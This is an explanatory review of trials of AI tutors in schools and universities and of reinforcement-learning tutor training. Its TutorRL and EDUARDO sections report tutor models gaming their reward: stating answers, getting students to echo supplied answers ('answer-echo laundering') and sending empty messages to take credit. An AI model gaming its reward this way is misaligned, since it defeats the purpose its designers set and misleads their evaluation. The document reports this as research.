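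To judge how much the AI contributed, Oreopoulos and Low compared their results with an earlier analysis, using the same MAP test, of Khan Academy without Khanmigo. In that analysis, each hour of practice over a year was associated with a gain of 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms where students mastered skills most efficiently. At those rates, the 10.8 hours of practice in the second year would have raised scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD without AI, a range that includes the actual gain of 0.08 SD.

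The trial could not isolate Khanmigo's effect, because no group had Khan Academy without it. The trial's own estimate is 0.0072 SD per hour, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.015. Within that range, Khanmigo could have added a good deal or nothing.

Khanmigo had little opportunity to help, however. In the second year, 96 percent of the students whose records the researchers could match messaged it at least once, but the typical student did so in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

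An outside company makes the MAP test, but the test isn't fully independent of the practice. Khan Academy imports each student's MAP scores and uses them to choose exercises in the four areas of mathematics that the test covers. If the program mainly improved what MAP measures, a different examination should show a smaller gain. Oreopoulos and Low therefore also registered Tennessee's state test as a main outcome, but those results were not yet final in August 2026.

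The trial provides almost no information about lasting effects. By the following autumn, students whose grade had used Khanmigo in the first year were only 0.005 SD ahead of the others. But their initial gain was just 0.02 SD, which was too small to determine whether it lasted.

### A state examination one year later

The best evidence from a test that the tutor did not set, and that students took well after using it, comes from ASSISTments. In an earlier trial in 43 Maine schools, Roschelle and coauthors (2016) found that seventh-graders who did their homework in ASSISTments scored higher on a standardized test at the end of the year. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, gives the effect as 0.18 standard deviations. The tutor did not set that test, but students took it in the same school year as the homework.

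*Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a second trial that followed students for another year. The researchers randomly assigned 63 North Carolina schools either to use ASSISTments for seventh-grade homework or to continue as usual. Teachers practised with the program for a year, and the study then followed the students they taught in 2019–20. The researchers planned to compare state test scores that spring and again at the end of eighth grade.

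When the pandemic closed the schools in March 2020, the state cancelled the first examination, and the researchers gave an online readiness test instead. What Works Clearinghouse's *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025) reports no significant difference on that test between students from the ASSISTments schools and the others. A year later, the ASSISTments students scored 0.10 SD higher on the eighth-grade state examination, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). The Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement* reports that 21.5 percent of them reached the state's proficiency standard, compared with 15.8 percent of the others.

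An effect of 0.10 SD moves a student only from the 50th percentile to the 54th. But the program took about 45 minutes of homework a week, and only 43 percent of its teachers kept using it after the schools closed. The examination also covered eighth-grade mathematics, so the students probably remembered enough from seventh grade to learn the next year's material a little better. Several of the researchers helped create ASSISTments, but the state wrote the test.

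Oddly, a gain appeared after a year although the researchers had found none at the start. The readiness test may have been too imprecise to detect it, since students took it online during the closures. Or the tutoring may have continued to some extent. ASSISTments is free, and Feng and colleagues note that eighth-grade teachers could choose to use it. Schools in the comparison group could get it from the summer of 2020, but the other schools already knew how it worked. If more of their eighth-grade teachers used it, some of the 0.10 SD would come from recent practice rather than from what students remembered.

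Missing scores are another reason for caution. Social Programs That Work (2024), a website that reviews trials of social programmes, reports that these schools had 9,073 seventh-graders with earlier test scores, but the analysis covers only the 5,991 who also had an eighth-grade score. What Works Clearinghouse still gives the trial its highest rating, partly because it judged the loss of schools and students to be low.

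The two ASSISTments trials also differed in which students gained the most. In Maine it was students with low earlier scores, while in North Carolina there was weak evidence that it was students with high earlier scores. A school that wants to use the program to help weaker students catch up can't rely on either result alone.

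## Trials of language-model tutors with the help taken away

A language model can solve most school exercises, so a student who practises with one can score well without learning much. Researchers have therefore tested students again without the model. Some trials found losses and others found gains, partly because the models helped students in different ways.

### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

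In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics practice and then tested them without it. The journal PNAS published their 2024 paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025.

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions each, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to take the practice seriously.

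Classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Control classes had their notes and textbooks. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer hidden prompt. That prompt contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes from the school's teachers, and it told GPT-4 to give hints but never the full solution. Adding the estimated effects to the control classes' averages gives these scores:

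| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent, a loss of 5.4 points, or about 0.19 SD. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent, or 36 points, and left exam scores almost unchanged. The 95 percent confidence interval for its effect on the exam runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2, so any learning it produced was tiny compared with the gain in practice.

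The textbook group tied for first on the exam, but a school that compared the three groups by their practice scores would have ranked it last. Asking the students wouldn't have corrected the ranking, because those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

Students took the exam at the end of the same session, so this trial measures the help gap almost in isolation. It can't show whether the GPT Base students later caught up or fell further behind.

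### Evidence that students copied

GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4, was right only 51 percent of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Its reasoning was wrong in 42 percent of its answers, and only its arithmetic was wrong in 8 percent. Students with GPT Base might have done badly on the exam because it taught them wrong methods, or because they let it do the work.

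GPT-4's errors help to separate these explanations. When GPT-4 tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, students with GPT Base scored lower on that problem but not detectably lower on the matching exam problem. If they had learned the wrong method, they should have used it again on the exam. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as bad reasoning did, although students who followed the working should have caught some of them. The students' messages are also consistent with copying. Students with GPT Base mostly just asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor sent more messages and, over the four sessions, increasingly asked for help or tried their own answers.

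This is fairly good evidence for copying, but the exam estimate is imprecise. The data are consistent with a loss of up to 11 points on an exam problem if GPT-4 had always reasoned wrongly about the matching practice problem. Control students also practised without AI, the same way they took the exam, so some of their advantage may come from the match between practice and test. However, GPT Tutor students practised with AI and did about as well as the control students, which is evidence against that explanation.

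Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so the trial can't show which change removed the harm. If GPT Base's wrong answers did little damage, withholding the solutions probably mattered more.

### Tutors that withhold the answer

Guardrails in the Turkish trial prevented a loss but didn't produce a gain. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports a much better result from a physics course at Harvard. In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues gave 194 students a tutor based on GPT-4. Each student learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in class, so the trial compared the same students under both conditions.

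Hendrick (2025) points out in *The emerging evidence on AI tutoring* that the classes were a strong comparison. Students worked on problems together and got feedback from the instructor, which usually teaches more than a lecture does. Even so, the public broadcaster KQED reports that students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, in less time. The tutor's instructions resembled those of GPT Tutor. The AI tutor revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try before it revealed anything.

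The tests came right after each lesson, so nobody knows how much of the advantage lasted. Students at home could also work at their own pace, while those in class had to keep up with everyone else or wait for them. No group worked through the same material at home without AI, which would have shown how much the pace mattered.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial that compared human tutors with Google's LearnLM, a model trained further for teaching. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools, who used Eedi, an online mathematics platform, in May and June 2025. Whenever a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, chosen at random.

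Seventeen human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted before the student saw it, and they approved 76.4 percent with no changes or only one or two characters altered. They found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question again | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

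Students with human tutors scored 26 points higher than students given hints when they repeated the question, but less than 5 points higher on a new question in the next unit, which they had to answer alone. A student who has just talked through a multiple-choice question with a tutor will usually pick the right option, whether or not she could answer another one like it. Students tutored by LearnLM scored nearly the same as those with human tutors on the repeated question, and 5.5 points higher on the new one.

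That lead is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a deficit of 1.4 points to an advantage of 12.4. The 10-point lead over hints is much more certain. The LearnLM Team and Eedi describe the learning as more durable, but each unit builds on the one before, and students got the new question whenever they moved on. A test weeks later might give a different result.

Withholding the answer can also frustrate students. When the human tutors rewrote LearnLM's messages, the most common reason, in 44 percent of cases, was to adjust the pace before the student became exasperated. One tutor described students who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it. At home, such a student can open another chatbot. In the Turkish school, a teacher and a staff member were in the room to prevent that.

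Restrictions don't always help either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students textbook material for an economics exam with money at stake. Some had only the text, some could use a GPT-4 tutor after a period of reading alone, and some could use it throughout. The last group did best. Unlike the Turkish students, they were trying to understand a text and had no practice problems for the chatbot to answer.

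### Choosing problems in a Python course

A tutor can also use what students type to a chatbot to decide what they should practise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same GPT-4o chatbot. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half, based on their answers and chatbot conversations.

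Students given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 56th. The think tank AEI reports that students wrote this exam by hand, in person and without devices. Few trials in this field have removed the help so thoroughly. AEI also reports that beginners gained the most.

The paper equates the gain with 6 to 9 months of schooling "by some estimates". Such conversions divide an effect by what students of that age usually gain in a year on broad tests. Older students gain little on those tests, so a modest improvement on one course's exam can look like most of a school year.

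Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial shows the benefit of choosing problems well but does not show whether the chatbot helped. Chung and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to increased engagement. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, reports that students practised for about an hour per module with the adaptive sequence and half an hour or less with the fixed one. If students practised for twice as long, they may have learned no more per minute. The extra practice would still be useful to a teacher, since getting students to practise voluntarily is hard, but achieving it is different from finding the problems they learn most from.

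### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) reported the largest loss, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. In autumn 2025, they randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add a GPT-4o study assistant to their course websites. The assistant drew on materials the instructor selected. The courses had 2,379 students and ranged from biology to English.

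In sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than those without it. Their recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. A newer draft, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, puts the loss across all courses at 0.29 SD, significant only at the 10 percent level. It also reports that homework scores stayed the same or fell. In the Turkish study, by contrast, students did better while using the AI and worse after it was taken away.

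Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused the losses, because only about 15 percent of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40 percent of those used it in only one session. If the assistant affected only its users, it would have had to lower their grades by 1.9 SD to lower the average by 0.29 SD. That would take a typical student to about the 3rd percentile, which is too large an effect to be plausible from a session or two with a study aid.

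Access could have affected other students if instructors changed their teaching. For example, an instructor who expected the assistant to answer questions might have set fewer online discussions, which would lower recorded participation for the whole class. Chance could also explain the result, since the trial compares 15 instructors with 15 others, and each set their own grades. If average grades vary between similar classes by 0.4 SD, two random groups of that size will differ by 0.29 SD or more about one time in twenty. Grouping similar courses reduces this problem, but comparing only sections of the same course leaves fewer instructors.

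Students in both groups could presumably use ChatGPT anyway, so the trial tested the effect of adding another chatbot. It also didn't test guardrails, because the assistant answered questions directly by default and only two instructors ended the semester with its tutoring mode switched on. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work.

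Students often make little use of AI tutors when nobody requires them to ask for help, as also happened in the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee. Stanford SCALE's *Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn’t Mean They’ll Use Them* describes two trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary school students. The students used it very little, even though they had dedicated time for two half-hour sessions a week. Liu and colleagues' results are weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades, but better evidence that a university can't expect much from adding a chatbot to a course page.

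### Tests a week or more later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave students tests without AI immediately after a study session and again about a week later. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool and had a GPT-4o account open on the screen. The others could use the internet and the library but no AI. About two-thirds of the students with access to AI used it.

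On the immediate test, students who had been allowed AI got 63 percent right, compared with 56 percent for the others. A week later the scores were about 55 and 50 percent. Both differences are 0.27 standard deviations. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the immediate test more often, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could explain up to a third of the gain on that test.

These students had an ordinary chatbot with no guardrails, like the Turkish students with GPT Base, yet they learned more. The difference between the tasks probably matters. In Turkey, GPT-4 could solve the practice problems, and solving problems was also what the exam required. At Middlebury, it could write the essay, but the test measured what students knew about the topic. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information, so the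 chatbot took over some of the work that the test did not measure.

Students who practise with AI may also learn more if they have to try first. In an experiment that Akgun and Toker (2024), in *Evaluating the Effect of Pretesting with Conversational AI on Retention*, describe, one group attempted questions about a statistical method before using ChatGPT for a problem, while another used it from the start. The first group did better on a later test. In a follow-up, Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed 89 undergraduates in a statistics course for seven weeks. Everyone began with questions from an AI that asked for more when an answer was thin and never gave the solution. After the normal lesson, students had three practice sessions with the AI, in one of three forms:

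| Practice over seven weeks | Final test |
|---|---|
| Recall questions adapted to the student's earlier answers | 78% |
| The same recall questions for everyone, with no feedback | 75% |
| Students asked the AI whatever they liked | 67% |

Adaptive recall beat free use of the AI by 11 points (p = 0.003). It did not reliably beat the fixed questions, so most of the benefit may come from having to recall anything at all, as the laboratory experiments suggest.

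Despite its title, the study can't show whether the gains from pretesting persisted, because every student had the pretest. Every student also practised with AI, so there is no estimate of what the AI added. The practice sessions ran through the seven weeks, so the last one may have come shortly before the final test. Students' scores on the first test had almost no relation to their scores on the final one, which is odd for two versions of the same 14-question test and suggests that it measured individual knowledge poorly. The paper describes the AI only as a large language model.

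### Less effort, or better recovery from mistakes

Copying is an extreme case of a broader explanation, that students learn less because they think less. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes sorted the AI users by their conversations. About half mainly had the chatbot explain things, and about a third had it do the work. Each effect in the table is measured against students without AI:

| | AI did the work | AI explained |
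|---|---|---|
| Essay quality, with AI | 0.54 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Essay quality a week later, without AI | 0.02 SD | 0.22 SD |
| Knowledge test, same day | 0.33 SD | 0.44 SD |
| Knowledge test a week later | 0.19 SD | 0.29 SD |

The students who handed the work to AI wrote the best first essays, but by the following week their essays were no better than those of students who had never had access to AI. The first essay was therefore a poor measure of how much they had learned. They had also spent 8 percent less time on the task than the students who asked for explanations.

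However, the students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to begin with. Several of these estimates are also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues that found a similar pattern and has the same difficulty. In that study, AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores, mainly for students who finished their homework unusually fast with unusually high marks. FutureEd reports that Rismanchian, who worked on the 2026 paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, calls this habit "cognitive surrender".

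AI might instead help by keeping students working after a mistake when they would otherwise give up or skim the solution. In the LearnLM trial, students almost always corrected their answer after a chat, while about a third of those given a hint did not. In the NUMI trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that students recovered better from mistakes with an AI tutor, though the gain a week later could be due to chance. These trials are good evidence that AI tutors help students recover during practice. They are much weaker evidence that this recovery produces lasting knowledge, because a conversation can help a student get the next answer right either by explaining the method or by narrowing the choices.

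### Which gaps the trials cover

The trials differ in how far they close the gaps of help, time and test:

| Trial | Model and date | Help removed? | Delay before the test | Who set the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, autumn 2023 | Yes | Same session | School's teachers |
| *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* | GPT-4, autumn 2023 | Yes | Right after the lesson | Researchers |
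| LearnLM Team and Eedi | LearnLM, May–June 2025 | Yes | Until the next unit | Eedi |
| Contractor and Reyes | GPT-4o, spring 2025 | Yes | One week | Researchers |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, autumn 2025 | Only in part, since grades include coursework | Up to a semester | Instructors |
| Chung and colleagues | GPT-4o, published 2026 | Yes | Up to five months | The course |
| Akgun and Toker | Unnamed, published 2026 | Probably | Seven weeks after the lesson, less after practice | Researchers |

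Most of these trials test people without AI help. Only Contractor and Reyes also wait a fixed time after the last use of AI before testing, as the NUMI trial did. They know of just two other experiments that measured retention, one testing cover-letter writing after a day and the other programming after a week. Both found gains of 0.41 SD.

None of the trials in the table used an outside examination. The Khanmigo trial, which is not in the table, did, and it checked scores again the following autumn. It therefore comes closest to covering all three gaps, though it could not isolate the AI's effect. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study with an outside test. About 6,000 Arizona middle school students had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins in 2025–26. Those who solved more than 50 problems over the year scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students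 who used it less or not at all. Usage was not randomly assigned, so the students who used it more may have been more motivated.

The published evidence may be too favourable overall. Contractor and Reyes pooled 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD, but Eedi warns that studies that find no effect are much less likely to be published. The average also combines systems that coach students with systems that answer for them, and most of the tests came soon after the lesson.

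### Newer models

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o with stronger models, and Google has built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models. It is hard to say whether this changes the results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT version 3.5 and those that used version 4. But both versions are now old, and the studies differed in many other ways.

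The Turkish data allow a rough guess about the effects of a more accurate chatbot. Bastani and colleagues estimated how the effect of GPT Base varied with GPT-4's error rate on each problem. Their estimates imply that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points on problems that GPT-4 always got right, compared with 14 points on average. The estimated effect on the exam for these problems was a loss of 3.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 9 to a gain of 2. These problems may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is only suggestive. A newer model that almost never makes a mistake in school mathematics would probably raise practice scores further, and without safeguards it would give students less reason to check its work.

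## Training tutors with a learning reward on simulated students

A hidden prompt kept GPT Tutor from giving answers away in the Turkish trial, but prompt writers can't anticipate which hint will help a particular student. Some researchers instead train tutors by reinforcement learning, so what a tutor learns depends on what its designers reward.

### States, actions and rewards

The designer of such a tutor has to define a state, an action and a reward. The state is the information the program has at a given moment, and the action is what it does next. For a tutor that picks exercises, the state might be its estimates of the student's skills and the action the next exercise. For a tutor that converses, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next message. The reward might be the student's score on a test at the end.

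The tutor is trained to maximize total reward, so it can learn to accept a wrong answer now for a better test score later. But it learns only from rewards that arrive within a training episode, which may be a whole course or a single conversation. If the episode ends with the conversation, nothing that happens afterward affects what the tutor learns.

Training a tutor takes more conversations with students than a school could provide. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes a tutor called EDUARDO that learns from batches of 256 conversations. A typical run has 100 batches, or 25,600 conversations, and the student normally attempts a test problem 16 times after each conversation. The run takes 10 to 12 hours when a language model plays the student.

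A simulated student can also restart from the same point. Suppose the student with the fractions writes 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. To learn whether a hint or a question works better at that moment, the program has to try both and compare the test scores. A real student would remember the first lesson during the second, but a language model can take the same lesson 16 times with no memory of the other attempts. Using simulated students also spares children the bad early versions of the tutor.

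### Earlier attempts with real students

In 1962, before this approach had its current name, Richard Smallwood, a doctoral student of the decision theorist Ronald Howard, tested a teaching machine whose choices were supposed to improve as more people used it. Ten years later, the psychologist Richard Atkinson used similar mathematics to teach German vocabulary. In Atkinson's model, each word was unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and the program earned one point for every word the student had permanently learned by the end. Atkinson measured this with a delayed test, assuming that students would have forgotten the temporarily learned words by then. Compared with presenting words in random order, letting students choose the words raised test scores by 53 percent, and letting the program choose raised them by 108 percent.

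Atkinson's reward already targeted durable knowledge, though only of single words. Many later experimenters judged their programs by a test at the end of the lessons or by how quickly students reached mastery. One program was designed to minimize the time spent on each problem, which it could do by choosing quick problems, and another to maximize the number of levels players completed in an educational game.

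A mastery rule also implies a reward. A tutor that uses Bayesian knowledge tracing in effect earns a point each time its estimated probability that the student knows a skill passes 0.95. The best choice of exercises could be quite different if the tutor earned a point for each skill the student actually knew, but it cannot observe what the student knows.

By the end of 2018, about 40 experiments with real students had compared learned policies with other ways of ordering lessons. A learned policy is a rule for choosing the next activity that a program has worked out from data. The learned policy beat every alternative in 21 experiments, often by 0.8 SD or more. It helped only weaker students in four, beat some alternatives but not others in four, and showed no reliable difference in ten. It did worse in one.

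The results depended heavily on what the program had to choose. Learned policies did best with flashcard-style material, where they won in 11 of 14 experiments and could draw on well-tested models of memory. They also did fairly well at choosing between worked examples and problems. But when they had to order topics that build on each other, as in a course on fractions, they didn't beat all the alternatives in any experiment.

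The overall count probably overstates how well the method works. Of the 24 experiments that found a benefit for all students or for the weaker ones, 17 compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other learned policies that had no record of success. Of 15 experiments in classrooms, only three found a clear advantage for students as a whole.

In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020) describe a later, larger trial, in which a program learned to assign activities to more than 1,000 people while they took an online course. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, the reward was based on the difference between a learner's scores on tests before and after the course. Bassen and colleagues conclude that their program compared well with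 two other ways of assigning activities when they considered learning gains, the number of activities and dropout together. The reward measured learning in real people, but the second test came when the course ended, so the program received no extra reward for choosing activities whose effects would last.

### TutorRL and the reward for telling

Programs like these choose from a fixed set of activities, but a tutor that writes its own messages can do far more, including give the student the answer.

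In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a mathematics tutor. The method and the tutor are now called TutorRL. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. They trained the tutor on 10,000 problems that the student could solve between 1 and 60 percent of the time, so that it had something to learn on each.

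For every problem, the program ran eight full conversations of up to 16 turns. Afterwards the student attempted the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view, and other language-model prompts judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful. The reward for a conversation was

reward = s − λx

where s is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, x is 1 if any judge objected and 0 otherwise, and λ (lambda) is a penalty that the designers choose. The program compared each reward with the average of the eight, then made the tutor's messages in the better conversations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

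Without the penalty, the quickest way for the tutor to get a high reward is to state the answer, which the student can then copy. Suppose good hints lead to five correct attempts out of eight and telling the answer leads to eight out of eight. With λ at zero, telling earns 1 and hinting earns 0.625. With λ at 0.5, telling earns only 0.5, while hinting still earns 0.625. But if the judges catch telling only 60 percent of the time, it earns 0.7 on average, which is again more than hinting. The right penalty therefore depends on how much telling helps, which varies with the problem, and on how reliably the judges catch it.

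Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained versions with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems, using a different model to judge leaks:

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
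| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled both the student's improvement and the share of leaks. A school that looked only at the middle column would choose the tutor that gives the answer away nine times out of ten. This is much the same mistake as ranking the Turkish groups by their practice scores, except that here training repeats it automatically thousands of times.

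Even a modest penalty removed most of the leaks. But the version with a penalty of 1.0 leaked more than the one with 0.75, so finding a good setting takes trial and error. The versions with low penalties also learned to help too much without quite stating the solution, such as by asking the student "2+3=?" when that was the only step left.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried their tutor with real students, and that truly measuring learning would require testing later whether students can transfer what they learned.

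### EDUARDO changes the test

Macina and Sachan, who both worked on TutorRL, later joined Manu Kapur on EDUARDO, which changes how the reward measures learning. The student takes the final test on a different problem and can't see anything the tutor wrote.

The work starts with 8,671 pairs of problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each original problem with new numbers or a new story while keeping the solution method the same. One pair asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and then of 34,034, which is 50. The researchers kept a new version only if Gemini got the same answer when it solved the problem again from scratch. Before any tutoring, the student, again Llama-3.1-8B, attempted each new problem 16 times to measure its starting success rate.

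The tutor then discusses the original problem with the student for a total of up to 22 turns. The tutor isn't given the solution, so it must solve the problem itself and infer from the student's messages what has gone wrong. When the conversation ends, the program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" and gives the student the new problem.

In the fractions example, the conversation might be about 1/2 + 1/3 and the test about 2/5 + 1/4. If the tutor wrote that the common denominator is 6, the student can't see that message during the test, and 6 wouldn't help with the new problem anyway. If the student wrote that it needs a number both denominators divide into, it can still see that sentence and use it to solve the new problem.

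The student attempts the new problem 16 times, and the program works out the normalized learning gain, a measure that Macina and colleagues took from research on physics teaching:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. If the student solved the problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and 10 of 16 afterwards, its success rate rose from 0.25 to 0.625, and the gain is 0.375/0.75, or 0.5. A rise from 0.75 to 0.875 also counts as 0.5, so the tutor gets as much credit for closing half of a small gap as half of a large one. If the student does worse after the conversation, the program uses the plain difference between the two rates instead.

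The tutor receives this reward only if everything it says is correct and it does not hand over the solution. Another language model judges each condition three times, and the majority decides. A conversation that fails either condition earns −0.2, whatever the student's gain. A tutor fails the second condition if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, even in a question. The program also reduces positive rewards when the tutor's messages or private reasoning run too long.

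Macina and colleagues argue that, unlike TutorRL's penalty, these conditions need no careful balancing, because telling the student the answer no longer raises the gain. They used the same settings for models of four sizes, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

### The same gain with and without handing over solutions

One might expect the new test to be enough. If the student faces a new problem without the tutor's words, handing over the old solution should be a waste of time, and training should get rid of it. Macina and colleagues checked this by removing one part of the recipe at a time from the smallest model. They tested each version on 494 problems, and also had a separate model compare its replies with those of human teachers in recorded tutoring conversations:

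| Version | Simulated gain | Handed over the solution | Reply preferred to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Removing the conditions hardly changed the simulated gain. Its 95 percent confidence interval was 0.21 to 0.29 for the full recipe and 0.20 to 0.27 without the conditions. However, the tutor handed over solutions about twice as often without them. Doing so no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so nothing in training discouraged it. With the conditions, the reward for a conversation that would otherwise receive about 0.24 drops to −0.2 if the judge detects the tutor handing over a solution.

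In the third row's version, more than a quarter of the tutor's messages reached the student empty because its private reasoning had used up the space, and an empty message can't reveal anything. The 13 percent is therefore not a sign that hiding the tutor's words is harmful. Each row also comes from a single training run, so some of the other differences may be luck.

Still, the table gives reason to doubt that a better learning measure will by itself produce a better teacher, because the versions teach quite differently and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Even with the full recipe, the small model gave away the solution in 31 percent of conversations. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in 9 percent, the same rate as before training, though training raised its simulated gain from 0.22 to 0.29.

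The measured leak rate also depends on the judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported a rate of 29 percent for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. In the EDUARDO tests, the same model gave away the solution in 93 percent of conversations, and TutorRL did so in 83 percent. The two studies used different instructions and different judges, so their figures don't contradict each other, but TutorRL looks much less successful at withholding answers by the newer standard.

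During development, the program also found ways around the masking. In one, the tutor told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it. The masking did not hide the repeated answer because the student had written it. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering", and under the final rules a tutor fails if it gets the student to repeat what the tutor has just supplied. Some tutors sent messages with no content and got credit for whatever the student worked out alone.

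### Why the tutor stopped assigning independent work

No one told EDUARDO which teaching moves to use, apart from what the two conditions and a general prompt ruled out. Macina and colleagues could therefore look at its messages to see what the reward had encouraged. They compared the largest model before and after training, using simulated students in situations drawn from real tutoring:

| Share of the tutor's moves | Before training | After training |
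|---|---|---|
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |

The drop in explaining and supplying answers probably comes from the conditions. The rise in requests for justification needs a further explanation, because the tutor could also have met the conditions with hints or analogies. A request for justification gets the student to write out its reasoning, and this written reasoning is all the student can take into the test.

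After training, the tutor stopped telling the student to work on something independently. Teachers do this to withdraw their support gradually, and the benefit appears over several problems or several weeks. EDUARDO's training episode ends after one conversation and one test, so independent work would use up turns, and its benefit would come too late to affect the reward.

The designers rewarded the tutor for what the student could do alone on a new problem, not for the immediate quiz score. The tutor still learned to stay involved until the end of each session because the sessions were so short.

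Giving a tutor a longer record of the student doesn't solve this. *RegulaTutor* (Li, Han et al., 2026) describes a system that consults 199 past records before it decides how to teach. It was better at finding facts in those records, by an average of 13 percentage points across nine model configurations. But its designers refine it by checking whether it reads the records correctly, and don't reward it for what the student can do afterwards. To learn when to step back, a tutor needs training episodes that continue after it steps back.

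### Rewards for memory and for staying

Vocabulary apps keep months of records, which makes longer episodes possible. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (Zhai, Song and colleagues, August 2026) presents AI-Tutor, which chooses the next English word for a learner to study or review. Unlike the memory-based schedulers in flashcard programs, it also accounts for the chance that the learner will quit.

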